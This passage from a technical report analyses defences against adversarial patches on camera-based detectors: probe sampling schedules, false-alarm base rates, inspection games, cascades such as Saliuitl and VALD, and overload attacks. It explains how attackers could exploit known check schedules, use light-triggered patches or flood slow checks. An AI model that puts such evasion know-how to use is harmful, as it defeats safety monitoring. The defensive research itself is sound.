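| 3 s | 90 | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| 10 s | 300 | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| 60 s | 1,800 | over 99.9% | 95.0% |

When a patch appears only briefly, the assumption hardly matters, because the main risk is that no frame showing it is checked. When a patch stays in view for longer, the assumption determines whether about one patch in 20 is never caught. The ceiling is uncertain, since 95 catches in 100 images are compatible with a true rate of about 89 to 98 per cent.

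The true figure probably lies between the two columns. Consecutive frames show the same person, the same patch and nearly the same background, so a cause of failure, such as a very large patch, will persist from one frame to the next. Results for other defences also depend heavily on the patch. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on street cameras, ran NAPGuard on 525 real photographs. NAPGuard flagged more than 350 frames with patches made by methods such as T-SEA, but had more difficulty finding natural-looking patches.

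Attackers can also train a patch to behave consistently from frame to frame. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *MotionPatch*, point out that a good average success rate can conceal failures on individual frames. They optimise a clothing pattern on walking figures in reconstructed street scenes and add a loss for uneven results:

$$L_{cont} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \left| c_t - c_{t+1} \right|$$

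Here $c_t$ is the detector's confidence that the person is in frame $t$. Confidences of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 in three frames give a loss of 0.5. Training treats the lower value of each pair as fixed, so it can reduce the loss only by lowering the higher one.

This consistency helps the attacker against the detector but gives the probe more frames in which a person disappears. An attacker who knew about the probe could also train a patch to evade region growing in every frame, which would bring the results closer to the right-hand column.

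### False alarms and the base-rate problem

The test on 100 clean images could not rule out a false alarm rate of 3 per cent for region growing. A single camera checked every 1.52 seconds could therefore produce up to 71 false alarms an hour.

Industrial plants have standards for how many alarms a person can handle. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than an operator can manage them, and gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example. Seventy-one alarms an hour is almost twelve in ten minutes. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites the EEMUA 191 guide, which recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. Region growing would need a false alarm rate of 0.25 per cent or less to meet that standard with one camera.

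Even a tolerable number of alarms can be useless if nearly all are false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. A detector that flags all 20 of those records and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others raises 20 true alarms and ten false ones, so two thirds of its alarms are real. With 100 false alarms a day and one true alarm for each of the two intrusions, only about 2 per cent would be real.

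In general, if a share $r$ of the checked frames contain a working patch and $f$ is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

The table applies this to one camera with one check every 1.52 seconds and attacks that last ten seconds.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real alarms, one attack a day | Real alarms, one attack a year |
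|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,705 | 0.4% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 57 | 10% | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | 6 | 52% | 0.3% |
| 0.001% | 0.6 | 92% | 3% |

A patch will probably appear in front of most cameras far less than once a day, so the last column is more realistic. Axelsson believes that staff who receive mostly false alarms soon learn to ignore every alarm. He adds that burglars have long known to defeat alarm systems in the daytime, when false alarms have made the staff careless.

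One worker could get a much better estimate of the false alarm rate in 13 hours by checking 30,000 independent clean images. If the method raised no alarms on them, the true rate would very likely be below 0.01 per cent. The images would have to come from many scenes, because 30,000 frames of the same empty corridor would provide little information.

Tests of related defences suggest a higher false-alarm rate. Feng and colleagues measured false alarms on 6,071 clean images. ObjectSeeker, which also compares the detector's output on parts of an image with its output on the whole, flagged 28.2 per cent of them. DetectorGuard flagged 15.5 per cent, whereas its designers had measured 1.7 and 4.0 per cent on other images.

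An operator could require a second check to confirm each alarm. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 3 per cent would fall to 0.09 per cent, or about two an hour. But a coat on a hook that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another 1.5 seconds later. Muting alarms from that spot would stop the repeats, but an attacker could then stand there unnoticed. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

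Alarms from a probe are easier to tolerate if the probe is used to discover new patches, because nobody has to respond at once and an analyst can review them in batches. At 20 seconds each, reviewing the 71 alarms from an hour of video would still take 24 minutes.

### Fixed and random schedules

A program could check every 46th frame or choose frames at random. A fixed schedule works better against an attacker who does not know when the checks happen, because it never leaves a long gap between them. But it fails completely against an attacker who knows the schedule and keeps the patch in view for less than 1.5 seconds at a time.

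A compromise is to store each block of 46 frames and then check one at random. The table shows the chance of catching a patch that is in view for one second, assuming independent outcomes.

| Schedule | Attacker does not know the timing | Attacker knows the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Every 46th frame | 62% | 0% |
| Each frame with probability 1/46 | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One random frame from each block of 46 | 58% | 52% |

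Under the last schedule, an attacker who knows the timing knows where each block begins, and does best to appear for half a second on each side of a boundary. The program picks a frame only after the block has ended, so the attacker can never know that the check is over and the remaining frames are safe. Storing the block delays the result by up to 1.5 seconds. This schedule also keeps one worker steadily busy, whereas independent draws sometimes select several frames in quick succession and create a queue.

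Game theorists have studied the same problem in inspections of factories and nuclear sites. In von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are time periods and catches a violation only by inspecting in the same period. With one inspection left and $n$ periods to go, the inspector should inspect now with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{n + b}$$

where $b$ is the penalty for a caught violation relative to the gain from a successful one. If $b$ is 1 and three periods remain, the probability is 1/4. If the inspector does not inspect, it rises to 1/3 in the next period, and an inspection in the last period is certain. A violator who acts at once succeeds three times in four. With a known inspection date, the violator would always succeed by choosing another period.

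Von Stengel also finds that an inspector who commits to this random schedule can deter all violations while inspections remain. Once the inspections run out, the violator can act freely, which is a reason not to give a probe a daily quota that an attacker could exhaust or wait out.

A patch stuck to a road sign for hours is more like the pollution studied by Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*. There, one inspection can catch a violation that began earlier, and the loss grows with the time before detection. The inspector raises a false alarm with probability $\alpha$ and misses a violation with probability $\beta$. If the whole period has length 1, the best strategy is to have inspected by time $s$ with probability

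$$H(s) = \frac{1 - (1-s)^{\alpha/(1-\beta)}}{\alpha}$$

until this reaches 1. With $\alpha = 0.03$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the inspection happens at a random moment in the first 62 per cent of the period. The violation then goes undetected for an average of 39 per cent of the period at most. With the best fixed time, a violator who knew it could raise this to 51 per cent. The inspection in this game is "silent", meaning that the violator does not notice it unless it raises a false alarm. A check on a stored frame is also silent, provided that nothing outside the system reveals it.

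Computer networks face a similar problem because they often inspect only a sample of packets. In *Security Vulnerabilities and Solutions for Packet Sampling*, Goldberg and Rexford warn that the sampling must withstand senders who shape their traffic to evade it, such as customers trying to avoid a bill.

### Patches that an attacker can switch on

An attacker can exploit a fixed schedule without walking in and out of view. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) made patches for stop signs that have no effect until a particular light falls on them or a particular object is nearby. They trained the patches to leave the detector's output unchanged under normal conditions and to change it when the trigger is present.

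In their outdoor test, a small vehicle drove towards a patched sign at 5 metres per second while a torch costing less than $17 shone coloured light on the sign. Three detectors recognised the sign in 85 to 93 per cent of cases without the light. With the light on, the hiding attack succeeded in 75 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the detector and the distance. In a separate test that used a traffic cone as the trigger, the attack on YOLOv5 succeeded in 95.5 per cent of cases when the cone was within 5 cm of the sign, but in only 51.5 per cent when it was 15 to 20 cm away.

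If the light shines for half a second, a randomly timed check has a 27 per cent chance of catching the patch. Checks at other times would find nothing wrong with the sign. An attacker who knew a fixed schedule could flash the light between two checks, though it would be difficult to learn the exact time of each check without access to the system. Coloured light is also less effective in bright sunshine.

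### Test objects in random places

A defence can also randomise what a check does. Feng and colleagues developed two kinds of picture that a program can add to a frame. The detector misses the first, called a canary, when a patch is nearby. They train the second, called a woodpecker, from random noise to counteract a patch, so that a hidden person becomes detectable again. If the detector finds a person only after the program adds the woodpecker, the program raises an alarm.

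Both pictures have to go near the hidden person. Like APEX, the program uses low-scoring boxes to find where that is; with YOLO, it uses those that score at least 0.05. An attacker could try to suppress these boxes too, but in a test on 40 images, this required patches with almost five times as many pixels on average, slightly larger than the person they were hiding.

With one woodpecker in a fixed position, adaptive patches evaded the defence in 228 of 488 images. When the program chose at random between two positions, no patch succeeded, even after more than 18 days of computing. Feng and colleagues also made 200 attempts to adapt natural-looking patches, a type they had not used in training, to the random versions of both defences, and none succeeded.

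These figures may overstate how well the random versions protect a single image. Feng and colleagues appear to count an attack as successful only if it defeats the defence completely. A patch that evaded five of the six arrangements of canaries would then count as a failed attack, although it would escape most individual checks. On video, however, the program can choose a new arrangement for each check, so such a patch would have only a 16 per cent chance of evading ten checks.

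Making new random choices each time makes a check less likely to keep failing on the same patch. Region growing could use the same idea by starting from a random part of the image instead of the block with the highest person probability. A patch could then no longer attract the starting point on every frame. The search would probably be slower, because many random starting points would be far from any person.

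Feng and colleagues trained canaries and woodpeckers on 16 to 120 attacked images for each detector, so these defences are not signature-independent. They still generalised well, with a combined F1 score of 0.961 on the attack methods used in training and 0.947 on others. Feng and colleagues also retrained SAC on the same known methods, but it scored only 0.037 on the others.

At about 0.1 seconds per image, this defence can check one frame in three. More checks also mean more false alarms. The woodpecker flagged 1.4 per cent of clean images and the canary flagged 4.9 per cent. At ten checks per second, the woodpecker's rate would mean about 500 false alarms an hour. Feng and colleagues suggest checking a random selection of frames to save time, but they did not test this approach, which would also reduce false alarms.

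### From a caught patch to a new signature

A probe becomes more useful if each catch improves the fast defence. Liang and colleagues propose comparing attacked and clean images to find a new signature, with heat maps to make the differences visible. They suggest using the signature-independent method to supply the attacked images. They do not describe the process in detail, but it could work as follows:

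1. The probe raises an alarm and saves the frame, along with the frames just before and after it.
2. A person looks at the frames and decides whether they show a patch.
3. An analyst cuts out the patch and pastes it onto many clean photographs at different sizes, angles and brightness levels.
4. The analyst looks for a trait that separates these images from clean ones, or retrains a model such as NAPGuard on them together with the older examples.
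5. The operator tests the new signature on clean video and on older patches, then installs it on the cameras.

The third step can also help with the second. If the detector still finds the people after the analyst pastes the cut-out pattern onto them, the pattern is probably harmless. With the original YOLO, a test on 100 photographs would take about two seconds. Pasting a grey square of the same size instead would show how much of the effect comes from covering the person. The test could wrongly clear a patch if the saved frame was blurred, or if the patch works only with a trigger that the pasted copy lacks.

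People should still confirm the result, because an attacker could try to corrupt the updates. For example, the attacker might repeatedly wear a popular football shirt along with a real patch, hoping that the next signature would flag the shirt. If this worked, the fast defence would raise false alarms whenever fans wore the shirt.

Zheng and colleagues found that retraining on new patches can help against related ones, so catching one patch may also protect against others. But if the probe never catches a patch, the updates won't include it and the fast defence will keep missing it.

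### What a trial would have to measure

A trial of the probe would need long recordings from real cameras and many patches, each filmed over many frames. It would have to measure:

- the false alarm rate for each camera, and how often the same object causes repeated alarms;
- the detection rate for each patch separately, to find patches that the check misses every time;
- how long patches stay in view, and on what share of those frames they work;
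- the detection rate against attackers who know the method and the schedule;
- how often reviewers reject a real patch or accept a harmless pattern;
- how well the updated defence detects the caught patch and related ones, and how many new false alarms it raises;
- the time from a patch's first appearance to an installed update.

The last of these determines how much the feedback loop can achieve against a persistent attacker. Suppose the probe takes time $C$ to catch a new patch, the operator takes time $U$ to install an update, and the attacker then takes time $M$ to make a patch that evades it. If this cycle repeats, the fast defence works for a share of the time equal to

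$$\frac{M}{C + U + M}$$

Liang and colleagues needed six hours to make a patch on their 2021 server. If the probe takes a day and the update a week, the fast defence works for only 3 per cent of the time. If the probe catches the patch almost at once and the update takes six hours, the share is 50 per cent. An attacker with a stock of different patches could lower this share, while an update that also stops related patches would raise it by lengthening $M$.

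## Letting a cheap test decide when the slow one runs

Unlike random sampling, a cascade uses an image's content to decide whether to run the slow check. It runs a fast test on every image and the slow check only on the images that the fast test passes on. The idea is much older than adversarial patches. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the Viola–Jones cascade as an early example, which uses computing time only on the parts of an image that pass fast early tests.

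If the cheap test takes $c_1$ per image, the expensive check takes $c_2$, and a share $q$ of images goes on to the expensive check, the average cost per image is

$$\bar{c} = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

The Grad-CAM filter takes 85 milliseconds and region growing takes 1,520, so with $q$ = 5 per cent the average time per frame is 85 + 76 = 161 milliseconds. A camera at 30 frames per second would then need about five workers instead of 46.

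Ninety-five images in 100 get a result after 85 milliseconds, while the other five take 1.6 seconds. The cascade therefore saves computing time but does not shorten the delay for suspicious images. Reducing $q$ to 1 per cent would lower the average time only to 100 milliseconds, because the fast test still runs on every image. If $q$ exceeds 94 per cent, the cascade takes more computing time than running region growing on every image.

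Suspicious frames also often come in runs. If someone in a boldly patterned coat stays in view for ten seconds, 300 consecutive frames could go to region growing, which would take one worker 7.6 minutes. An operator could avoid most of this work by checking only a few frames of each suspicious object.

### Which images to pass on

If the fast test passes on only images with high Grad-CAM scores, the cascade can catch only patches that have this signature, even though region growing could catch patches without it. The filter missed 28 of the 50 patches that Liang and colleagues altered to evade it, while region growing caught 47 of the 50 when it ran on every image. If the fast test missed the same 28, at most 22 would reach region growing.

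Zmask, the defence that looks for strong activations inside the detector's network, has such a gate. As *SpaNN* describes it, Zmask measures over-activation as a single number and applies its mask only if that number exceeds a threshold. It would therefore not mask a patch that fools the detector without causing unusually strong activations.

If region growing ran on every image that the filter did not recognise, it would run on those with unknown patches but also on nearly all clean images. The average processing time would be about 1,605 milliseconds, slightly more than for region growing alone.

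To save time and still catch unknown patches, the fast test has to clear images that look clean and send the rest to the slow test. Sending a clean image wastes only 1.5 seconds of computing, whereas an attack in a cleared image goes undetected. A designer can set the threshold using clean images alone, for example so that the fast test clears the most ordinary 95 per cent of them. This determines how often the slow test runs on clean images, but not how many attacked images also look ordinary enough to be cleared.

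The cascade catches an attack only if both stages flag it. If the cheap test flags 90 per cent of attacks and the slow check catches 95 per cent of those, the cascade catches 85.5 per cent. A false alarm also requires both stages to flag the image, so false alarms become rarer too. If the cheap test flags 5 per cent of clean images and region growing, the slow check, wrongly flags 3 per cent of those, the false alarm rate is 0.15 per cent. At 30 frames per second, that is still 162 false alarms an hour, and the real number could be higher because a strange but harmless scene may trigger both stages.

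### Saliuitl: detect first, then repair

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, in *Saliuitl*, presented a patch defence with this structure at the CVPR conference in 2025. Their defence repairs an image only after a separate test has detected an attack:

1. The program takes the output of an early layer of the detector and adds up its feature maps to get a single map of activity.
2. It compares this map with 20 evenly spaced thresholds, from zero to just below the map's highest value. Each threshold produces a binary map, with ones where the activity reaches the threshold and zeros elsewhere.
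3. It describes each binary map by four numbers: how many ones there are, how many clusters they form, the average distance between points within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters.
4. A small neural network turns the resulting 80 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a limit, the detector's original output stands.
5. Otherwise, the program starts from the highest threshold and works down. At each step, it fills in the image regions that correspond to the clusters, runs the detector again, and adds any new objects to the output. It stops before the filled area reaches half the image.

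Using many thresholds shows how the activity is distributed. Suppose ten positions have the values 1 to 10, and the thresholds are 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5. The numbers of positions at or above each threshold are 10, 8, 6 and 3. If the values are instead six 1s, three 9s and one 10, the numbers are 10, 4, 4 and 4. A patch that strongly activates a compact area could produce this kind of curve, which is flat after the first drop, and the curve shows this without a designer having to choose a single threshold.

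However, the small network learns from examples. According to the supplement to *Saliuitl* (2025), the network for object detection was trained on clean images and copies of them with one patch made by Thys and colleagues. The main tests used a different published patch that the network had not seen, but both patches work by lowering object confidence. The gate is signature-based, and an image whose patch barely disturbs the early layers might never reach the repair stage. An operator can lower the score threshold to send more images to repair, but this also causes more unnecessary repairs.

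Byrd Victorica and colleagues counted only images in which the attack had worked. The recovery rate is the share of these images for which the defence restored the correct prediction. The lost prediction rate is the share of the clean versions of those images for which the defence made a correct prediction wrong.

| Defence | INRIA, one patch: recovered / lost | INRIA, patch on every object: recovered / lost | Pascal VOC, one patch: recovered / lost |
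|---|---|---|---|
| Saliuitl | 59.1% / 1.5% | 47.5% / 0% | 54.0% / 2.9% |
| ObjectSeeker | 65.2% / 0% | 41.9% / 0% | 64.8% / 0.6% |
| NutNet | 31.8% / 15.2% | 12.9% / 7.3% | 16.4% / 15.4% |
| PAD | 31.8% / 30.3% | 22.4% / 25.1% | 29.4% / 25.7% |
| Jedi | 30.3% / 45.5% | 17.3% / 36.3% | 24.2% / 45.5% |

Saliuitl damages far fewer clean images than NutNet, PAD and Jedi, as a gate should. The single-patch test on INRIA is small, because the attack worked on only 66 of 288 images. Saliuitl repaired 39 of those and ObjectSeeker 43. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried 100 limits for the score and reported the best one for each type of attack. They tuned the other defences too, so the comparison is reasonable, but an operator facing an unknown patch cannot choose the limit this way.

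The time saving is smaller than the design suggests. The small network needs less than two milliseconds, but clustering the binary maps takes much longer. *Saliuitl* says recovery takes notably more computation than detection, yet on object-detection images its plots show both clustering and recovery taking more than two seconds with 50 thresholds. If the two stages take equally long, skipping recovery saves at most half the time. Clustering also takes longer on clean images than on attacked ones, which is a drawback because most of the images tested will be clean.

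A gate that needs less computation works almost as well. One variant used only the number of ones in each binary map and needed no clustering for detection. On INRIA with one patch, it recovered the same 59.1 per cent but lost 3.0 per cent of clean predictions instead of 1.5. Another variant used the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of each binary map, with similar results. In a map of zeros and ones, the share of ones determines all four statistics, so they add no information to the count. Using ten thresholds instead of 20 would also save time, and in every dataset most of the benefit of adding thresholds appeared between four and ten.

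In the adaptive attack, Byrd Victorica and colleagues optimised patches against both the detector and the gate. Giving more weight to evading the gate lowered the gate's accuracy, but the patches then hid far fewer objects. The same patches also reduced the recovery rates of PAD and NutNet, although the attack used no knowledge of either.

### VALD: clear the clean images first

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) defends vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and reply in text. It addresses faint perturbations spread over the whole image, not patches, but its cascade is still instructive because its fast test works in the right direction.

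The test makes ten altered copies of the image by cropping it slightly, masking some pixels, blurring it or compressing it. The model's vision encoder converts the image and the copies into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content. The test clears the image if the copies remain similar enough to the original on average:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{sim}\big(z(x),\, z(T_k(x))\big) \geq \tau$$

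Here $x$ is the image, $T_k(x)$ is its $k$-th copy, $K$ is 10, and $z$ is the encoder. Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ using only clean images, so that about 5 per cent of them fail.

If an image fails, the model describes the original and all ten copies. A second test compares the descriptions and clears up to another 1 per cent of images. For the rest, a larger language model combines the descriptions into one, keeping what appears in most of them and omitting anything that appears only in the description of the original.

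On one graphics card, describing an image takes 1.8 seconds without a defence and 1.9 with the early test. The remaining stages add 21 seconds, for a total of 22.9. If 95 per cent of images are clean, the remaining stages run on about 5 per cent of the clean images and nearly all the attacked ones, so $q$ is about 9.75 per cent. The formula gives an average of 1.9 + 0.0975 × 21 = 3.9 seconds, close to the 3.8 seconds that Kadvil and colleagues report. If only half the images are clean, the average is almost 13 seconds. SmoothVLM, an earlier defence that processes every image in full, takes 52.7 seconds.

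Across three models and three attacks, VALD detected between 91.2 and 99.9 per cent of attacked images. The lowest figure came from Qwen3-VL, but running the full defence on every image barely improved that model's descriptions, so most of the missed attacks had probably done little harm. Checking whether missed attacks do harm is a useful way to judge any fast test, because an attack that fails anyway does not need to reach the slow stage.

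When 95 per cent of the images were clean, about 43 per cent of the images that VALD flagged were clean. These false positives would be a nuisance if each one raised an alarm, but in VALD they only added processing time, and the descriptions of clean images did not get worse. When Kadvil and colleagues used the threshold from one photograph collection on another, the test still flagged nearly all attacked images but also flagged more clean ones, which again added processing time rather than reducing coverage.

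VALD's test would probably work poorly on printed patches, because Thys and colleagues train their patches to keep working when the image changes a little. The embeddings of the ten copies might therefore agree but all be wrong. One whole-image attack that used cropping during optimisation was unaffected by a defence that relied on cropping alone. None of the three attacks was designed to pass the complete early test.

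NutNet is a more plausible fast test for patches, because it flags any part of an image it cannot rebuild. If it took 71 milliseconds, as in the benchmark, and passed on 5 per cent of clean images to region growing, the average time per clean image would be 147 milliseconds. Its threshold could be much more sensitive than the one it needs for repairs, because a few suspicious blocks would be enough to pass an image on and the test itself would not paint over anything. It would be most important to evaluate this combination on natural-looking patches.

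### Running both and flagging whatever either flags

An operator with enough hardware can skip the gate and run both defences on every image. It can then treat an image as attacked if either defence flags it, rather than requiring both to do so as the cascade does.

| Arrangement | An attack escapes if | A clean image causes an alarm if | Computing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | either stage misses it | both stages flag it | 161 ms at $q$ = 5% |
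| Both on every image | both defences miss it | either defence flags it | 1,605 ms |

If the filter misses a share $m_1$ of attacks and region growing misses a share $m_2$, the share that both miss lies between

$$\max(0,\; m_1 + m_2 - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(m_1,\; m_2)$$

If the misses are independent, it is $m_1 m_2$. The rates measured by Liang and colleagues give the following results.

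| Patches | Filter misses | Region growing misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 4% | 0.32% | 4% |
| Altered to evade the filter | 56% | 6% | 3.4% | 6% |

Liang and colleagues proposed combining the two methods but never measured the combination, so its true rates are unknown. In the worst case, every patch that region growing missed also got past the filter, so the filter added nothing.

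The two methods probably miss some of the same patches, since a very large patch can defeat both. Other failures should affect only one method, such as when a patch merely lacks high Grad-CAM scores. Counting the patches that both methods missed would have shown the overlap in this sample, but 50 patches are too few to confirm a rate as low as 0.32 per cent. That would require more than 900 patches with no joint misses, which would take almost eight months to make at six hours per patch on the 2021 server.

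Two defences with false alarm rates of 1 and 3 per cent together flag between 3 and 4 per cent of clean images. The filter only alters the image, so it would first need a rule for raising alarms. It could, for example, raise one when the detector finds a person in the filtered image but not in the original. Liang and colleagues did not measure how often this happens on clean images.

A mixed arrangement could keep the filter's quick alarms and still save time by not running region growing on every image. The filter would raise an alarm for patches it recognises, and a separate test would clear images that look clean and send the rest to region growing. If this test sends 90 per cent of the altered patches to region growing and all errors are independent, 8.6 per cent of these patches would go undetected, compared with 3.4 per cent when both defences run on every image.

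### Inputs that overload the slow check

A cascade gives an attacker a new target, because someone who can make ordinary frames look suspicious can fill the slow check's queue without hiding anything.

Gu and colleagues demonstrated this attack on an image classifier split between a small device and a shared server. The device classifies an image in 1.3 milliseconds if it is confident and otherwise sends it to a larger model, which takes 27.4 milliseconds. The attack changes images slightly to lower the device's confidence. When the attacker had full knowledge of the small model, the attack raised the share of images sent to the server from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent. In a separate test, applying the same perturbation to every image raised the share from 45.9 to 78.8 per cent.

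The server's load is

$$\lambda_c = \lambda_b q_b + \lambda_a q_a$$

where $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_a$ are the numbers of ordinary and malicious images per second, and $q_b$ and $q_a$ are the shares sent to the server. With 25 of each per second, the load rises from about 23 images per second to 36.5, which is all the server can handle. In simulations based on measured processing times, the slowest 1 per cent of ordinary requests to the server then took at least 1.6 seconds. This was between 2.3 and 12.8 times as long as without the attack, depending on how the requests were spaced. Gu and colleagues altered digital images, so their results do not show that a printed pattern would have the same effect through a camera.

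A more efficient cascade is easier to overload than theirs. An attacker can multiply the load on the slow check by at most $1/q$, which is about 2.2 for their classifier but 20 for a cascade that normally passes on 5 per cent of frames. With one camera at 30 frames per second, three workers can normally keep up with region growing in such a cascade. If every frame looked suspicious for a minute, almost 1,700 frames would be waiting at the end, and clearing them would take another 14 minutes. Someone in a conspicuous shirt might cause this while an accomplice walked past with a real patch.

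Attackers can also make each check slower. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) adds many phantom objects to a detector's output while preserving most real detections. This overloads non-maximum suppression, the step that removes overlapping boxes. In *Overload* (2023), an attack of this type made one image take about ten times as long to process on a small Nvidia computer. Region growing would slow down more because it runs the detector repeatedly.

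Researchers disagree about how practical such attacks are. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent evaluation of four attacks on non-maximum suppression, including these two. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, and graphics cards processed the extra boxes too quickly for them to cause serious delays. There is stronger evidence that cascades are vulnerable. In another experiment the survey describes, an attack made a network divided between a device and a server send at least 96 per cent of inputs to the server.

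*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) trains detectors to withstand latency attacks. Another defence is to limit the work that enters the slow check, which does not require recognising the attack. Gu and colleagues tested such limits in *GateDrain*. Each user has a budget for server use, trusted users have priority, and the system keeps the device's own answer when the server refuses an image. An attacker can get around individual budgets by creating many accounts, so they added a shared limit for all untrusted users. This contained the flood of requests but also turned away honest users, and the estimated accuracy for all honest users fell from 89.7 to 85.5 per cent.

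Budgets work better for cameras, because an attacker cannot create new cameras. Giving each camera its own budget would stop a flood at one entrance from delaying checks at the others. It is harder to decide what to do with frames beyond the budget. Treating them as clean would let an attacker flood the queue and then walk through unchecked, while raising an alarm for each would let anyone trigger alarms.

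A better fallback is to choose randomly among the suspicious frames and tell the operator that the queue is full. In the example with three workers, region growing could still check about one frame in 15. If outcomes on different frames were independent, it would have an 86 per cent chance of catching a patch that stayed in view for one second.
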